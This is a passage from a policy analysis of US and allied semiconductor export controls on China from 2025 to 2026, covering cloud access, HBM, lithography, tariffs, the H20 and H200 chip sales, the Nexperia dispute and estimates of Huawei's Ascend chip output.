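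**Cloud access.** The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 and gave operators that already had Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the deadline is 17 February 2027, and BIS will judge applications case by case.

Moonshot is a good test because it rents its training chips and prefers foreign providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that, according to a person familiar with the company who spoke to Reuters, Moonshot expected the interval to grow from 6 months to 12 or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. If each release is a similar advance, this would halve Moonshot's g. But the forecast comes from an unnamed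 source and concerns one company. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on foreign data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips, so China's lead developer could be one that would lose little computing power.

**Finished AI chips.** A sales ban stops a rival from adding computing power almost at once, because a customer can install a finished chip soon after delivery. The November rule also required licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. A week after it took effect, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four Asian countries. China's total computing power responds more slowly, taking six months in the illustration above to fall a third below what it would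 have been.

Cutting off foundry output would plausibly take 4 to 9 months to slow a rival. Foundries had 120 days to finish Huawei's chips in 2020, and packaging and installation add more time. The cutoff would take much longer to slow a buyer with a stockpile of dies, as Huawei had by early 2025. The rule against making AI chips for Chinese customers is already in force, so the remaining gains come from enforcing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS has now given foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is harmless.

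**HBM.** An HBM shortage can stop AI chip production as soon as stocks run out. Nobody has published a reliable figure for Chinese stocks, so the range in the table is a guess. CNAS recommends stronger HBM controls to prevent diversion to unauthorised buyers. Chinese substitutes reduce the effect of a shortage but are slower. Tom's Hardware lists 144 gigabytes of memory at 4 terabytes per second for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, compared with 288 gigabytes at 19 to 22 terabytes per second for Nvidia's Rubin.

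**Servicing.** The usual claim is that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce a growing share of defective chips within 12 to 18 months. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), a report by a Dutch news site, gives this figure without naming an engineer, company or study as its source. The claim is plausible because lithography machines need regular calibration and replacement parts, but it comes with no estimate of how much defects would increase. Factories could also slow the increase by storing parts, training their own engineers or stripping some of the more than 300 ASML machines in China to repair others. Chips take about four months to pass through production and packaging, so on these figures data centres would be affected after 16 to 22 months. China's own toolmakers could shorten the disruption, and the Dutch and American governments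 still disagree about whether to ban servicing.

**Immersion DUV machines.** IO+ reports, again without giving a source, that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of these machines for three years of expansion. Foundries that make AI processors may have smaller stocks, in which case a ban would affect them earlier. A ban would leave every installed machine running, and the time needed to build a new factory also suggests that its effect would be delayed by years.

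**EUV machines.** The Netherlands refused in 2019 to allow exports of EUV machines to China, but four years later SMIC could still make Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip on older machines. The refusal hurts China more with each new generation of chips, because SMIC needs more and more exposures to match what EUV does in one. Even if the Netherlands allowed the exports, SMIC would need a long time to install the machines and learn to use them before it could make chips with them.

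### Slowdowns of 6 months, 18 months and 5 years

For a slowdown of 6 months, Taiwan matters most among the four, because TSMC makes the chips that Chinese companies would try to rent, smuggle or order through intermediaries. South Korea comes next, because Chinese companies that got more Korean HBM could use it within a few months to package processors now held up by a shortage of memory. The United States and countries outside the four that host rented chips, such as Malaysia, would face the most urgent decisions. A new Dutch or Japanese rule on chipmaking machines would add almost nothing to a slowdown this short.

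An 18-month slowdown makes South Korea more important, because China's stocks of HBM would probably run out before it ended. A Dutch ban on servicing chipmaking tools would start to have an effect only near the end, unless it had begun about a year before the slowdown. A Japanese ban on photoresist sales could reduce the output of Chinese factories well before a servicing ban did, because photoresist spoils within months.

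Over five years, the Netherlands and Japan matter most, because China needs their machines and repairs to replace foreign chips with its own. But a US lead could not support a slowdown that long without an agreement with China. With D = 0.6, China could gain no more than 0.12 powers of ten of effective compute a year, so its algorithms would also have to improve very slowly. At g = 0.5, the United States would need to start with D = 2.5, or more than 300 times as much effective compute as China. Under an agreement, the machine controls would help mainly by limiting how many untracked chips China could make.

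The same delays reduce the damage if an ally abandons its controls during a slowdown. If the controls have held g at 0.5, China needs about 14 months. If an ally then lifted a control, China would still need about 13 months if g returned to 1.0 only after a year, but about 9 if it returned after 3 months. A Dutch decision to sell EUV machines again would therefore do little harm to a one-year slowdown, while a collapse of the controls on HBM or foundry output could ruin it.

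Machine controls from past years, such as the Dutch refusal of 2019, still help a short slowdown because they are part of the reason China has fewer chips when the slowdown begins. Governments that want a larger lead in 2030 would have to tighten machine controls several years earlier, before they knew whether anyone would use the lead for safety.

### What chip controls do not stop

Every estimate so far assumes that China has to train its own models. But a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, fit on ordinary storage devices. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, D would fall to zero for that model. China would still need chips to run it, so the controls would still limit how many copies it could use. Good security at American companies is the main defence. Alexander argues that safety rules can help, citing a Californian law that requires large developers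 to report how they protect unreleased weights.

Algorithms spread even more easily. Alexander thinks that most advances in one country quickly reach the other, by publication or theft, and that Chinese models up to 2025 showed no clear advantage in efficiency. If he is right, algorithms from abroad supply part of China's g even when it can't buy any chips. American companies could withhold more of their research during a slowdown, but they would lose help from outside researchers who check and improve it.

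The third route is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, which saves a developer much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own design changes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but there is other evidence that the practice is common. The Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists examined more than 300 papers, patents, company documents and job adverts and found Chinese developers training on American models' answers.

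American companies can make distillation harder without any ally's help. People familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, had missed its planned November release, and one of them partly blamed American companies' safeguards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that such safeguards would slow Chinese companies sooner than limits on rented chips would. He said distillation mostly helps with post-training, the stage that refines an existing model between major releases. Pretraining, which builds a new model's basic abilities, needs far more computing power, so losing rented chips would delay the flagships.

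The two kinds of restriction also reinforce each other. Anthropic points out that a company still needs a certain amount of compute to distil effectively. A Chinese company that can copy another model's answers also needs fewer chips to reach a given level of capability, which weakens every control in the table.

During a slowdown, Chinese companies could keep distilling the American models already on sale, and restricting access to only some of those models would not stop them. A source told Reuters that when Moonshot found it harder to get training data from Anthropic and OpenAI, it began distilling from Google's and Meta's models.

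## January 2025 to March 2026: tariffs, chip sales and Chinese retaliation

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced limits on AI chip sales to most of the world. Earlier controls had covered China and a few dozen other countries, and smugglers had responded by moving their business to countries that were not covered, such as Malaysia. The new regulation, known as the AI diffusion rule, was meant to keep the largest clusters of AI chips in the United States and a small group of allies.

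### The AI diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The rule sorted countries into three groups. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off from the chips, and about 120 countries faced caps on how many they could buy. Eighteen allies were exempt, including Japan and South Korea, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The Netherlands and Taiwan were also exempt.

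The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains the caps. Each country in the middle group could import up to the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with Washington. A single company could buy about 1,700 a year without a licence. Big cloud providers could apply for trusted status to build more, but none could put more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one of these countries. The rule also restricted where companies could store the weights of the most powerful models.

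Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

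The second reason had some truth in it. CNAS (2025) also reports a backlash from allies and partners, which is understandable because the rule put Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, in the middle group. But the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had little reason to object, since they could buy American chips freely before, under and after the rule.

### Tariffs on the same allies

President Trump gave the four countries a much clearer grievance on 2 April 2025, when he announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner, citing American trade deficits. The rates were 32% for Taiwan, 25% for South Korea, 24% for Japan and 20% for the European Union. He exempted chips for the time being, and a week later he cut most rates to 10% to allow time for negotiation.

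Each government negotiated separately with the United States over tariffs. In July 2025 Japan accepted a 15% tariff and promised to invest $550 billion in the United States. The EU and South Korea also agreed to 15%, and South Korea promised $350 billion of investment. Taiwan faced a 20% tariff from August. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise South Korea's rate back to 25% because its parliament had not yet passed the law needed for the investment. A month later the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorise them, and Trump turned to other laws to impose tariffs.

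The tariffs had nothing to do with export controls, but they weakened one of the ways Washington could press allies for more controls. A tariff threat persuades a government only if that government expects relief after complying. South Korea had complied, or was about to, and was threatened again within six months.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April, a week after the tariffs, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China, because Chinese buyers might use it in supercomputers, according to Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The Institute for Progress, which supported the restriction, argued that Tencent had already done so. Until then, the H20 had been the best AI chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. It was slow at the calculations used to train models but could exchange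 data with memory and other chips very quickly, which suited it to inference, the work of running a finished model for users.

The ban lasted three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the change to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave another reason on television, saying the chips were part of a trade deal over magnets.

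China had created the need for that deal in April, when it responded to the tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths (metals used in strong magnets) and the magnets made from them. Within weeks some car factories abroad were running short of magnets. If Lutnick's account is right, China used its own chokepoint to loosen an American chip control in about three months.

In August the administration added the condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD hand over 15% of their revenue from these sales. At the end of that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published any regulation requiring this (Fortune, 2025). That may be because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

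By then China no longer wanted the chips. Lutnick had said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and Phenomenal World reports that the remark so angered officials in Beijing that they told companies not to buy the H20. Nvidia earned about $60 million from the licensed sales, after writing off $4.5 billion on H20 stock and orders when the ban came in.

### Threats against allies in the AI Action Plan

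Nine days after Nvidia announced the return of the H20, the White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China* quotes the main instruction on allies, from the section "Align Protection Measures Globally", which was to "encourage partners and allies to follow U.S. controls, and not backfill". Under the plan, the United States should use the FDPR and secondary tariffs against allies that did backfill. A secondary tariff punishes a country for its trade with a third country. For example, if Japan went on selling China a machine that American companies could not sell there, Washington could raise its tariff on Japanese cars.

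The plan also called for controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines, since the United States and its allies mostly controlled only the complete machines. According to WorldECR's *AI 'Action Plan' paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025), officials were to write a strategy to "induce" allies to adopt matching controls, working through small groups of countries as well as treaty bodies.

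Biden's officials had also threatened to use the FDPR, but privately, and they had offered to exempt governments that adopted their own controls. The plan made the threat public and put much less emphasis on rewards. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) noted the lack of incentives and argued that the plan treated the rest of the world mainly as a market for American technology. When the plan came out that July, Dutch and Japanese officials could also see that Washington had just reopened its own chip sales to China. Members of Congress later tried to write the threat into law with the MATCH Act.

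### Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

South Korea and Taiwan had a more immediate problem, because four of their companies' factories in China use American tools and spare parts, which the October 2022 rule would have cut off or slowed down. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, and TSMC runs a foundry for older types of chip in Nanjing.

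Washington had dealt with this by making exceptions. It gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver within days of the 2022 rule. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that a year later BIS worked with the South Korean government to make the waiver more lasting through its list of validated end users. A supplier can ship approved goods to a factory on this list without applying for a licence each time. TSMC's Nanjing factory received the same status.

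On 29 August 2025 the administration announced that it would end the arrangement, calling it a loophole that gave foreign companies a privilege in China that American chipmakers lacked. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the three Korean-owned factories from the list effective 31 December, and TSMC soon said its Nanjing factory would lose its status on the same date. BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep running but nothing that would expand or upgrade them.

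Washington replaced the old permission with annual approvals, although in theory each shipment of parts would have needed a licence. At the end of December it approved a year's worth of supplies for Samsung and SK Hynix, and on 1 January 2026 TSMC said it had also received an annual licence.

The factories kept running, but their owners now had to apply for permission every year. This gives the United States leverage over South Korea and Taiwan that it does not have over the Netherlands. If South Korea refused to join a new export control, the United States could delay the next renewal. The permission is also a poor reward for cooperation, because the United States can withdraw it after a year. The 2023 arrangement that South Korea negotiated was meant to be indefinite, but it lasted just over two years.

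### Rare earths, October 2025

China's April licensing rules covered rare earths and magnets leaving China. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry added five more metals and announced that, from 1 December, the controls would also apply to goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of its value. ASML, for example, would have needed Beijing's approval to ship a $200 million lithography machine to Taiwan if the machine contained $200,000 worth of them. China also said it would review applications connected with logic chips of 14 nanometres or below case by case.

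This mirrored the American minimum-content rule, but with a far lower threshold. A second provision copied the FDPR by covering goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. The ministry acted ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones, which immediately brought thousands of Chinese subsidiaries under American controls.

Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%, but both governments backed down after he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. China kept the April licence requirements, so it could still delay magnet deliveries.

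An article in Phenomenal World, written two weeks before the meeting, argued that China was better prepared than the United States for a long fight over supply chains. The outcome supports the weaker claim that China could make Washington withdraw a control within weeks, though China had to suspend its own new rules for a year in return. China's October rules would have hurt ASML, Tokyo Electron and TSMC at least as much as any American company, but the allied governments took no part in the talks and learned of the suspension from an announcement.

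### The Nexperia dispute

The Netherlands was already in its own dispute over Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes billions of simple chips a year, such as those that switch a car's lights or windows on and off. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia. The United States had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the new ownership rule of 29 September 2025 extended that listing to Nexperia.

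The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took control of Nexperia's major decisions under a 1952 law on the supply of goods in emergencies. He said he feared that its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Zhang. The government denied acting on American orders, but court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the American controls.

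On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, where the company packages most of its chips. European carmakers warned that production lines would stop, and Honda cut output in North America. After Trump and Xi met, Beijing began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after he signed it and nine days after Washington suspended the ownership rule that set off the crisis. Zhang remained suspended, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

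The Nexperia dispute did not concern AI chips, but it is the closest the Netherlands has come to serious economic harm over a measure against a Chinese company. The refusal to sell EUV machines never led to such harm, because China had not cut off anything the Dutch economy needed immediately. The Nexperia dispute showed that China could do so, and that the Dutch government would look for a way to end the dispute within weeks. China could cut off supplies in the same way over ASML during a slowdown.

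### Pressure on Japan

Japan's quarrel with China began on 7 November 2025, when the new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Under Japanese law, such a threat would allow Japan's forces to fight alongside US forces. China demanded that she retract the statement, advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood.

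In January 2026 China moved to industrial goods. It banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they might strengthen the Japanese military, and opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chip factories use to deposit thin films. In February it banned all exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese companies and organisations, several of them part of the shipbuilder and arms maker Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

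Takaichi did not withdraw the remark, and her party won a large majority in an election that month. China had also held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands. Japan has been building up other supplies since then, though it still buys most of its rare earths from China.

It is unclear how far this bears on chip controls. China was punishing Japan for a statement about Taiwan, not for its licensing rules on chipmaking equipment, which had been in force for more than two years. A government that resists pressure over its own security might give in sooner over an American policy it did not choose. Washington's support was also lukewarm. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump, who wanted to protect his truce with Xi, had advised Takaichi not to provoke Beijing. Tokyo denied the report.

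### Permission to sell the H200

After the truce, the US made a larger concession. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China and that the government would take 25%. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra had urged senators to resist pressure to sell chips of this class to China. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) compares loosening chip controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization.

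BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to send such chips to China. Now it would judge them case by case, if the chips were no more powerful than a set limit and the seller met several conditions:

- The seller could ship no more than half as many chips of a given type to China as it had shipped to customers in the United States.
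- The exports could not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that American customers needed.
- The buyer had to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory had to test the chips in the United States.

The easier treatment applied only to chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip had to go to the United States for testing before it could go to China. A 25% import tariff, which JD Supra (2026) describes as a parallel action, applied when the chips arrived, so the government could collect revenue without taxing exports.

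This rule was odd for the allies because it licensed an American company to sell China a chip made with technology that Washington had asked three other countries to withhold. The H200 carries 141 gigabytes of an advanced type of HBM, which the December 2024 rule prevents SK Hynix and Samsung from selling separately to Chinese companies. Its processor comes from a TSMC production line that uses ASML's EUV machines, which the Netherlands does not let ASML sell to China. The foundry condition went further and ranked TSMC's customers by nationality, without any decision by Taiwan.

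Nearly three months after Trump's announcement, a US official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In March Huang said that Nvidia had licences, had orders from several Chinese customers and was restarting production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026).

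Beijing was now causing most of the delay. In January it had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, but it then required separate approval for each purchase and gave none for months. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes no deliveries to the mainland before the summer of 2026, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each. Sales then picked up. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them to China, without explaining why (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)).

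By March 2026, the American reversal had added almost nothing to China's computing power. China's policy of protecting Huawei and other domestic chipmakers had much of the effect of a ban. That policy is a weak basis for a slowdown, because if Beijing had decided that it needed the chips more than it needed to help Huawei, the three companies could have installed a few hundred thousand of them within months.

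### Pax Silica and the deal with Taiwan

While Washington loosened its controls, it tried to tie allies more closely to the American supply chain. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on cooperation over minerals, chips, energy and data centres for AI. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign. By April 2026 there were 14 signatories, including the Netherlands, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Taiwan endorsed the principles in a joint statement with the United States in January 2026 but did not sign the declaration.

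Pax Silica is not based on a treaty and does not oblige any member to refuse a sale to China. CoCom had no treaty either, but its members kept a common list of controlled exports and could veto exceptions to it. The Pax Silica declaration is closer to a statement of which countries want to build AI together. It may make later agreements easier, since the governments now have a regular reason to talk, but each still makes its own licensing decisions.

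The agreement with Taiwan had more substance. In January 2026 Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit to support them. In return the United States cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Taiwanese chipmakers could also avoid separate chip tariffs if they built enough capacity in the United States.

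Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their factories gives the United States a reason to defend the island, an idea they call the silicon shield. The Trump administration, however, wants American factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of its chip capacity impossible. The Stimson Center argues that closer ties between companies could strengthen the shield, but it reports that the administration's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

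Taiwan's trust in Washington probably matters less to a slowdown than its dependence on Washington. The US already controls TSMC's sales to China without asking Taipei, and Taiwan put Huawei on its own export control list while it was negotiating over a 32% tariff. Factories in Arizona would give Washington more leverage, because American law applies to them directly. They would also make Taiwan more nervous about any American deal with Beijing, and a slowdown might well end in such a deal.

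### Did the reversals weaken allied controls?

On one reading, Washington's actions in these fifteen months gave its allies less reason to bear costs on its behalf. It put tariffs on them, threatened them over backfilling and allowed sales of better chips to China than before. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2025 that Japan and the Netherlands might refuse new controls on chipmaking machines, or even lift existing ones, if the United States restricted chip sales to its own allies. Trump never restricted those sales, but the tariffs gave the two countries a comparable grievance.

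The other reading is that allied controls stayed where they were whatever Washington did. The record up to March 2026 fits this better.

| Control on China | Who decides | January 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Blocked | Blocked |
| Newer immersion DUV machines | Netherlands | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Japan | Licence needed | Licence needed |
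| Sales to Huawei | Taiwan | No Taiwanese listing | Licence needed |
| HBM newer than HBM2, sold separately | US | Blocked | Blocked |
| Nvidia H20 | US | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| Nvidia H200 | US | Refusal presumed | Case by case |
| Korean and Taiwanese factories in China | US | Lasting permission | Annual licence |

No allied government relaxed a major control, and Taiwan added one. The Netherlands also added controls in April 2025, but it had announced them before Trump took office. Japan and the Netherlands kept their controls on chipmaking machines despite Chinese pressure, even at the height of the Nexperia crisis.

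The fact that the allies kept their controls is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks. Keeping a rule takes no new decision, and a government that lifted one would have had to justify it to Washington during a tariff negotiation. The controls also still let the allies' companies sell China a great deal of equipment.

The first reading better fits the controls that the allies declined to add. Since at least 2024, American officials had wanted the Netherlands and Japan to stop their engineers from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, but neither country did. Both had already been reluctant under Biden, before any of the reversals, so Trump's policies can explain at most why they grew no more willing. Confirming the first reading would take a case in which an ally agreed to a costly new control and then withdrew because of something Washington did. Nexperia comes closest,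 but there the Dutch gave way mainly to Chinese pressure on car factories.

The controls that changed were American, and those would matter most in a short slowdown. A Dutch or Japanese official deciding in 2026 whether to bear the cost of a new control had to consider that the United States might trade away its own controls for Chinese magnets.

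## What Chinese chipmakers could produce by late 2026

By late 2026 China could make complete AI chips at home, though in small numbers and with considerable foreign help. SMIC printed the processors on Dutch machines, and Huawei finished many of them with Korean memory it had stockpiled before the December 2024 ban. How much time export controls can gain depends partly on how fast Chinese firms replace each of these suppliers.

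### Printing fine patterns without EUV

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3. Epoch AI puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030.

SMIC's main handicap is that it has to use DUV light rather than EUV. In one exposure, a lithography machine can't print lines with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) smaller than k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ is a factor that can't fall below 0.25. The limit is about 36 nanometres for an immersion DUV machine (λ = 193 nanometres, NA = 1.35) and about 10 nanometres for an EUV machine (λ = 13.5 nanometres, NA = 0.33). The finest layers of a 7-nanometre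 chip need a half-pitch of roughly 15 to 20 nanometres.

SMIC gets below 36 nanometres by multiple patterning, which means building one layer in several passes. In the simplest version, the factory prints and etches every second line, then prints the lines in between. In another, it coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and dissolves the line, leaving two narrow walls. Doing this twice gives four lines for each one printed. CXMT uses this quadruple patterning for its newest DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

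Every pass adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, and must align with the last to within a few nanometres. If a chip needs 30 extra steps and 99% of chips survive each one, only 74% survive them all. The extra passes also occupy the lithography machines for longer, so a factory needs more machines to process the same number of wafers.

Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work, the same process would produce only 12% working dies at 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size a lithography machine can print.

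Huawei seems to have chosen smaller dies to reduce this problem. Its 2025 processor, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them from the stock TSMC had made. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres. By the formula above, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. The 70% starting point is an assumption, and SMIC's true yield could be well above or below it.

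SMIC also makes chips slowly. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished package, compared with about three for similar work at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If that is right, a ban on servicing chipmaking machines would take 20 to 26 months to affect Chinese data centres, rather than the 16 to 22 implied by a four-month production time.

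### Counting Huawei's processors

Huawei publishes plans for its AI chips but not full production figures, so outsiders estimate its output from leaked plans, factory capacity or the memory it can get.

SemiAnalysis counted about 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is similar, at 800,000.

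Estimates for 2026 vary more widely. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg reported in 2025, citing people familiar with Huawei's plan, that the company aimed to make about 600,000 of the 910C and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. At two dies per processor, that would be at most 800,000 processors. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million, based on the memory available for each model, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expects the same number.

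Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) uses factory capacity to calculate that China could make enough dies for 1.2 million Ascend processors in 2027 if yields are poor and Huawei gets a quarter of the country's 7-nanometre capacity. If half the dies work and Huawei gets half the capacity, the number exceeds 6 million. Both figures are upper limits because they don't account for memory supply.

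| Source | Year | Ascend processors | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, in The Decoder | 2024 | 507,000 | Estimated shipments |
| SemiAnalysis, in The Decoder | 2025 | 805,000 | Projection, with a stock of TSMC dies |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Estimated production |
| Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc | 2026 | At most 800,000 | Leaked plan for dies, at two per processor |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Memory available for each model |
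| Rhodium Group | 2027 | 1.2 million to over 6 million | Factory capacity and yield, ignoring memory |

Factory capacity is the looser limit on production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei needs at most 20,000 of them to make millions of Ascend dies a month. Huawei is also building its own factories. But other customers want the same wafers, including Cambricon, a Chinese rival that aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

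### China's share of new computing power

Counting processors overstates Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because each Huawei processor is much less powerful. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same processing power on paper. Huawei's 1.5 million processors in 2026 come to 880,000 H100 equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore 3.8% of Nvidia's, reaching 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

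Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, so China's total would be 0.88 ÷ 0.8 = 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or 4.8% of Nvidia's output.

Estimating China's share of world output also requires an assumption about other companies that make AI chips, such as Google and AMD. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. If the other companies get as much processing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, the world makes 23 ÷ 0.52 = 44 million H100 equivalents, and China's share is 2.5%. If they get half as much, the world total is about 34 million and China's share is 3.3%. With Epoch AI's highest figure for Huawei, China's share would be about 5%. A fair estimate is 3%, with a range of 2% to 5%.

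China already has far more computing power than these shares suggest. Rhodium Group cites an Epoch AI estimate that China held 15% of the world's AI computing power in April 2025. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally or smuggled.

Huawei's processors also fall short of their rated performance more often than Nvidia's do, because their software is less mature. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and could not finish a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chip design arm says software barriers have fallen over the past 18 months, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), and DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year.

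### Korean memory and its Chinese replacement

HBM supply currently limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks before the December 2024 rule and that 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes, went to Huawei. Huawei had used about 122 million gigabytes by the end of 2025. The remaining 45 million or so would supply 280,000 processors with 128 gigabytes each, after a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging.

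Memory smuggled in 2025 is enough for another 150,000 processors of the older 910C type, bringing the 2026 total to 430,000. The smuggling figure is little more than a guess, because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

The rest of the 1.5 million processors are Ascend 950s. About 750,000 of these are a version that probably uses slower, cheaper memory from CXMT. That memory suits the early stage of answering a user's request but not the later stage, when the processor reads from memory constantly. Epoch AI expects another 240,000 to use Chinese HBM and 80,000 to use smuggled HBM.

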